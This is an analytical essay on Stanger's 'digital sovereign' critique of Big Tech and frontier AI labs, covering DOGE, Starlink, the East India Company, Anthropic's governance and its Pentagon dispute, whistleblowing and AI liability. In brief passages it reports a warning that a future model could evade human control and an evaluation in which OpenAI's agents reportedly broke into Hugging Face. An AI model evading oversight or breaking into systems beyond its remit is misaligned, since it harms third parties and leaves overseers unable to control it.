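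Some of Stanger's predictions held up. According to the Taipei Times piece, by April 2025 Musk had targeted regulatory agencies and used the Federal Trade Commission against businesses reluctant to advertise on X, his social network. That is close to the retaliation Stanger expected, although the account comes from a critic, not a court or an auditor. She also doubted that the Republican Congress would intervene. In a review of 2025, the technology writer Molly White concluded that Congress had "declined to exercise its oversight powers".

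The prediction about money was wrong. Private digital currency did gain ground, but through an act of Congress and with currencies tied to the dollar, and the best-known beneficiary was Trump's family rather than Musk. On Grok, the essay showed that DOGE staff might be able to copy the data, but not that anyone had given it to xAI. A federal court had already temporarily barred them from copying it. The court acted within weeks, which counts against the idea that oversight always arrives too late.

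Stanger describes DOGE as "a private company taking over government operations", but no company took anything over. An elected president appointed Musk to a government office and could dismiss him from it. Musk had a real conflict of interest while he held that office, but Starlink is a better example of private power. His authority at DOGE ended when he left the job, but he still owns Starlink's satellites and doesn't need a president's appointment to control them.

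### Company or state?

In the 2024 essay, Stanger described the East India Company as "an extension of the British state", in contrast to today's multinationals, which operate across borders and answer to no single country. In both 2025 essays, she instead treats the Company as the precedent for these multinationals.

Her 2024 description is closer to the history. According to a Lowy Institute review of the historian William Dalrymple's book on the Company, the founding charter authorised the Company to "wage war", and it enjoyed great support from Parliament. This is hard to reconcile with Stanger's "nothing more". The Company had a state's permission to fight from the start, so it is a poor example of commerce drifting into government unnoticed. People also noticed at the time. The statesman Edmund Burke called it "a state in the guise of a merchant", according to History News Network's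 *William Dalrymple's Case Study*, and Adam Smith called it "a strange absurdity".

The analogy can still hold after this correction if today's companies are also closer to the state than Stanger allowed in 2024. Verfassungsblog calls Musk's relationship with government "state symbiosis", meaning that he gains by partnering with the state and using its resources, not by shrinking it. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes the companies and the federal government as a ruling coalition whose relationship is close but full of conflict. On this reading, the Company is a good precedent, but "digital sovereign" becomes a worse name for today's companies, because they would be partners of a government that voters can still change, and that government would bear much of the blame for what they do.

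The Company also had an army of more than 200,000 soldiers at its peak, twice as many as Britain's own. It could collect taxes from people who had never agreed to deal with it. Technology companies can cut off a service or make a post hard to find, and Ukraine found that this can matter on a battlefield, but they can't jail anyone or seize a harvest.

### Dalrymple's lesson

Dalrymple once emphasised this difference. In *The Anarchy*, quoted in a review by Reardon, he wrote that the Company had no exact modern equivalent and that Facebook had no regiments of infantry. He has since moved towards Stanger's view. Dalrymple (2026), in *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo*, the Italian translation of an essay the New York Times published that August, says Big Tech is in many ways now as powerful as the Company at its height, though he grants that the companies have no standing armies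 or territory. His evidence includes SpaceX's share of the satellites launched into orbit, which rose from under 10 percent in 2014 to about 75 percent in 2025.

Stanger also notes that in June 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit, which she says puts them in one way ahead of the Company's men. The opposite reading seems at least as natural, since reserve officers answer to a chain of command headed by the president.

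Dalrymple has a more convincing account than Stanger of how a company gains a hold over a government. In a passage quoted in *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026), he describes the East India Company's crisis of 1772. A famine made worse by the Company's negligence had killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, its share price had collapsed, and its directors asked for a bailout. About 40 percent of the House of Commons held its stock, and British public credit relied heavily on that stock. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and passed the Tea Act so that it could sell its surplus tea directly to America, which led to the Boston Tea Party. Parliament protected the Company because it couldn't risk letting it fail, and efficiency played no part in the decision.

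Britain eventually took back control. The House of Lords began the impeachment trial of Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor general, in 1788. But the Company kept its Indian possessions for another 70 years, until the rebellion of 1857 convinced the government that it might lose India. The Crown took over the Company's territory and army, and the Company closed less than two decades later. According to Common Dreams, Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations" and that governments still have the means to do so but lack the "political nerve" to use them.

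That is a more hopeful lesson than Stanger's warning of "permanent subordination", but it doesn't provide the accountability she wants. Britain nationalised the Company to keep its empire. Indians had no more power to remove the Crown than they had had to remove the Company, so by Stanger's standard they gained very little. A modern government could likewise seize a satellite network without giving the people who depend on it any say.

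American politicians may also be growing more willing to challenge technology companies. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, reports that winning candidates across the country campaigned against Big Tech in the November midterms. Two of them, the governor-elect of Texas and a senator-elect from South Carolina, ran on a moratorium on new data centres. Michigan's senator-elect called for a federal agency to regulate the most capable AI models. These are promises so far, and a moratorium on data centres would not change SpaceX's satellites or Meta's feeds.

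### Pol.is and EuroStack

Stanger's alternatives involve building public technology. Taiwan's government has used Pol.is to bring thousands of citizens into making policy. The online platform is meant to help people who disagree find ways to cooperate. She takes this as proof that democracy can move "at technological speed". But it addresses only one part of her complaint about slow oversight, which is how quickly a government works out what the public wants. Officials still have to write and enforce rules, and faster consultation would not have determined what SpaceX did in Ukraine.

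EuroStack, a European effort to build independent digital infrastructure, deals with that dependence more directly. If Ukraine had had a comparable European satellite network, Musk's terms of service would have mattered much less. In October 2026 it had no such network, and Starlink was still vital to its war effort. India offers more evidence that public systems can work at scale. StratNews Global points to the national identity system Aadhaar and the payments network UPI, which both operate nationwide, and suggests extending the model to cloud services and AI.

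However, public ownership would not have prevented the abuses Stanger feared from DOGE, because the government already owned the payment system that Musk's staff entered.

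## How well does the argument fit frontier AI labs?

Stanger's 2025 essays dealt mostly with Starlink, Meta and DOGE. She addressed the frontier labs directly in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026). She argues that because people increasingly read, remember and make decisions through AI, a few firms are writing a new constitution for American life without asking citizens. In her account, a lab trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and can change the terms of use alone, and users can't take the history they have built up with its model to a rival. Stanger calls this arrangement authoritarian in structure, whatever the owners intend.

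Anthropic uses the word "constitution" for the document that guides how its model, Claude, behaves. According to the California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the document ranks Anthropic's instructions first, then those of the businesses that build on Claude, and then those of users.

Stanger has said very little about individual labs. Her main example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its most capable model from the public and offer it to about 50 vetted partners. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown security flaws, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Stanger accepts that restricting access "may well have been the responsible course", but objects that one company made the decision alone. She also discusses a proposal by Google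 DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, for an industry standards body. She mentions OpenAI only in passing and does not discuss xAI; her 2025 warning about Grok concerned government data, not how xAI develops AI.

She has said even less about catastrophic risk. She thinks users should have to prove their identity and location before they can use AI capabilities that could help someone make a pathogen. The essay does not discuss human extinction or AI that escapes human control. But Anthropic itself warned in June 2026 that an AI breakthrough perhaps two years away could produce a model that evades human control entirely, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. When Stanger asks who holds power, she assumes that somebody does. If nobody can control an AI system, making its owners more accountable won't be enough.

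Stanger also overstates how much of their infrastructure the labs own and how hard they are to leave. Google owns its data centres, but her own essay mentions a lab that has committed to buying $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider. Chatbot users can switch without losing touch with friends, unlike people who quit Facebook. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was courting developers frustrated with Claude. Losing an accumulated history does make switching harder, and Stanger's proposal to let users take it with them, like a phone number, would make it easier.

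### The roadmap with Danielle Allen

Stanger had earlier co-written a more conventional plan with five others. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) sets out how governments could regulate AI on the principles of power-sharing liberalism. According to this political theory, developed by the Harvard philosopher Danielle Allen, a just society requires that all its members share in power as equals.

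They start from the claim that technology should advance human flourishing, which requires autonomy. Autonomy includes negative liberties, such as privacy and free expression, and positive liberties, such as voting and helping to run one's community. They argue that existing AI rules protect privacy and safety but neglect people's participation in government. They also want AI to expand what workers can do rather than replace them, because people need the economic means to take part. They then give government six tasks.

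| Task | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Prevent and reduce harm | Existing agencies enforce consumer, labour and anti-discrimination law, and a new AI regulator coordinates them |
| Detect and control new capabilities | The regulator licenses labs that expect to produce new capabilities and sets conditions for releasing models; the Department of Energy invests in public computing power |
| Block bad actors | Audits, security testing and tools that identify synthetic media |
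| Steer towards public goods | Public research money for uses such as health and education |
| Build expertise | Technical graduates spend part of their careers in public service; agencies hire staff trained in ethics |
| Strengthen democratic control | Ranked-choice or approval voting, nonpartisan primaries and digital tools for public participation |

The paper goes further on catastrophic risk than anything in Stanger's 2026 essay. It asks federal agencies to test frontier models for potential catastrophic or existential dangers, meaning those that threaten a whole community or all of humanity. It is sceptical of writers who, it says, took cues from science fiction, but it calls the choice between present harms and future catastrophes a false one. Existing agencies can handle bias and fraud while a new body watches for emerging capabilities. This division of work leaves open how much money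 and political attention each problem should get, and how long a government should delay a useful model because of a danger that may never arrive.

The paper's proposals don't involve Section 230, the centre of Stanger's own work that year. The paper also recommends a new federal regulator, while in her Daedalus essay she dismissed a new agency for social media as too slow. The two positions are compatible, since licensing a handful of labs is a much smaller job than keeping up with billions of posts. But licensing has legal problems. Mark (2025) warns in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment and administrative law both limit how the government can control AI models.

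By 2026 Stanger had turned from federal agencies to local institutions. Her essay proposes a network of small AI systems that these institutions would run, starting with public libraries. A county historical society, for instance, could have one that answers questions from old deeds and newspapers. It would have limited computing power and a charter that expires after three years unless the society's board renews it. Stanger puts the cost of the full network at $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. She says the yearly cost is about 2 percent of what the industry spends on infrastructure each year.

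Stanger once wanted universities to found such a system, but she no longer does because they increasingly depend on the labs for computing power and research credits. The roadmap is a mild example of the problem, since Microsoft helped fund the research network behind it.

Her evidence that citizens can do this comes largely from Taiwan. In 2024, 447 people chosen by lottery deliberated online about deepfake investment scams, and within months the government had written their concerns into law. But they helped write rules for platforms, which is different from running AI systems. A library's AI also wouldn't have given the public any say over Mythos Preview, though the regulator in the 2024 paper could have, by setting the conditions for its release.

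### Liability and advertising

Stanger has not worked through what her older arguments about platforms imply for the labs, so the conclusions from applying them here are not hers. In Daedalus, she wrote that Congress must repeal Section 230 to confront the threats of generative AI. *Sunset Section 230 and Unleash the First Amendment* (Lanier, Stanger and Tang, 2026) again called for an end to the law. But Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provides, and when ChatGPT answers a question, OpenAI's own model writes the answer. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover chatbots, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing, GZERO Media reported.

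Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 protects AI companies from liability for what their systems generate. In March 2026, the court in Bouck v. Meta refused to protect Meta under Section 230 because the company's generative AI had allegedly helped write the advertisements. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object that such a tool is neutral, since what it writes depends on what the user asks for. Their argument is stronger when an advertiser dictates a slogan than when someone asks a chatbot about a neighbour and gets a false accusation back. According to Fortune (2025), Senator Josh Hawley backed a bill stating explicitly that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Ted Cruz blocked it.

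If Cox is right, repeal would barely affect the labs, because people can already sue them in the way Stanger wants to allow against platforms. Such suits may still fail, and Eric Goldman's blog (2026) reported that the court later dismissed Bouck anyway because federal securities law overrode the claims. The new law that Stanger and colleagues proposed in *Sunset and Renew* might affect the labs more. It would hold "proprietary algorithms accountable for demonstrable harm", and Congress could word that to include AI models.

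Advertising, which Stanger blamed in 2022, also explains the labs less well than it explains Facebook. Anthropic's revenue had tripled to $30 billion by April 2026, mostly because of its coding tools, and the company has promised to stay free of advertising. But OpenAI announced in January that it would test advertisements in its free and cheapest versions, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2026), and Google has long relied on advertising. Subscriptions also give companies a reason to keep people hooked, because a customer who depends on a chatbot is less likely to cancel. Stanger doesn't blame advertising in her 2026 essay, which fits her move towards treating private control itself as the problem.

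### Oversight that the labs set up themselves

Her criticism of Facebook's Oversight Board applies better to AI labs. She calls a company's efforts to hold itself accountable "oversight cosplay", and points out that Zuckerberg neither consulted nor warned the board before he rewrote Facebook's speech rules in January 2025. Anthropic made a comparable change in February 2026, when it softened the central commitment of its safety framework, according to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026). It could do this because the commitment was self-imposed. Anthropic explained that one company can't keep such a pledge when its rivals face no similar limits, which is a good argument for putting the limits into law.

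Anthropic's ownership structure includes a stronger check than Facebook's Oversight Board. Fortune described the structure in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the directors. The Oversight Board could overrule Facebook about a post but had no say in who ran the company. On almost everything else, though, Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that control only once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules allow that power to be amended.

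Neither users nor ordinary shareholders can remove the people in charge of these labs. Two of OpenAI's founders once objected to this kind of arrangement. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* quotes a 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". They objected to what the structure would allow, whatever Musk intended, and Stanger says much the same about the labs today.

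Outside evaluations go some way towards letting the public learn how the labs use their power, but they don't let anyone outside a lab stop a release. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The 2024 roadmap suggested adding representatives of the public to the labs' boards, which would at least give outsiders a vote.

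Hassabis's proposed standards body would test models before release for cyber, biological and deception risks, and passing would eventually become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Stanger expects it to fail as Facebook's Oversight Board did, because its template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Wall Street funds to regulate itself. But the standards body could have more force than Facebook's board, which was voluntary, whereas American brokers generally have to join the Authority and a federal agency supervises it. It is harder to answer her other objection, that a model could pass every test and still reach the public through a company in which users have no say.

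### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic had a $200 million defence contract and was then the only AI contractor with models running on classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful use". On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to cooperate, according to Diplomatic Courier. If it didn't, he might cancel its contracts, invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, or declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *I've been studying Big Tech for a long time* (Sylvain, 2026) recounts that Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon made the declaration, and the government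 cancelled the contract.

On one reading, a private company was setting limits for an elected government. Dean Ball and Russ Roberts discussed on a Hoover Institution podcast whether a company may demand such red lines in matters of national security. Voters can't replace Anthropic's founders as they can a president. Still, Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon than SpaceX had over Ukraine's army, and turning down the work didn't amount to governing the Pentagon, because the Pentagon could go elsewhere. It had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it can run without the developer's permission, and OpenAI quickly stepped in.

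On the opposite reading, the government was coercing a company. The Renovator's *The Pentagon vs. Claude* notes that Anthropic was refusing changes to its existing contract. Platformer pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated Claude both as essential enough to commandeer and as too dangerous to buy. Hegseth's announcement would have barred companies such as Amazon and Nvidia from working with Anthropic, but Anthropic said the letter it received only stopped contractors from using Claude in their defence work. According to The New York Times' *The AI laden future we feared is already here*, many legal experts expected judges to be sceptical, because the military was still using Claude in the Iran war.

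The evidence for coercion is stronger, and it makes "digital sovereign" an awkward name for Anthropic. But the company was not necessarily defending the public. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls Anthropic's stance "primarily posturing", since the company knew what it was getting into when it took the contract. Whatever its motives, Anthropic's limits mattered only for uses the law allowed, and for those uses the public had to rely on a contract it had no part in negotiating. Stanger's 2009 complaint about government by contract fits this case better than her newer one about sovereigns.

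The argument also fits the events that followed. On 2 June Trump signed an order under which labs voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency picks the models through a classified process. According to Stanger, officials sent the detailed framework privately to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and will not publish it.

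### Whistleblowers inside the labs

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the labs to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous ways to report risks, and not to punish people who go public when those channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

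Stanger's own definition of a whistleblower has a similar gap, since it requires evidence of illegal or improper conduct. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly in September 2026. He said AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He was warning about something the companies do openly, so whether he meets Stanger's definition depends on whether the race itself is improper, which is the point in dispute.

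California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closes the gap. The state's general whistleblower law already protected employees who report lawbreaking. SB 53 adds protection for those who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so many of the engineers who train models may not qualify. It also covers only reports to the authorities or within the company, while Stanger's whistleblowers may go to the press as well.

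Congress could also override SB 53. Proposals to pre-empt state AI rules often exempt "generally applicable" laws, which the Institute for Law & AI takes to mean laws that do not single out AI. On that reading, SB 53 would not be exempt, because it applies specifically to AI.

### Courts, customers and voters

The labs answer to some outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. An elected state government is trying to hold a lab responsible for what its models did, and Section 230 would be a strange defence, because the case isn't about something a user posted. But the state's claim is so far only an allegation, and the suit came four months after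 the break-in. If the harm had been catastrophic, a lawsuit afterwards would have been of little use.

Customers can punish a lab faster by moving to a competitor. They are likely to leave over price or quality, but risks that fall mostly on other people give them less reason to do so.

Legislatures could act before harm occurs, but they have done little so far. In September the leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that they should moderate the pace of development. In *Holding up more voices in this big week*, Palfrey (2026) doubted that much would change and wrote that the field had "very few meaningful limits from governments of any kind". The November elections may make a difference. Marwick notes that Manny Rutinel, who co-sponsored the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, won a House seat in Colorado on a platform that included AI accountability. SB 53 shows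 that a legislature can regulate the labs without changing Section 230.
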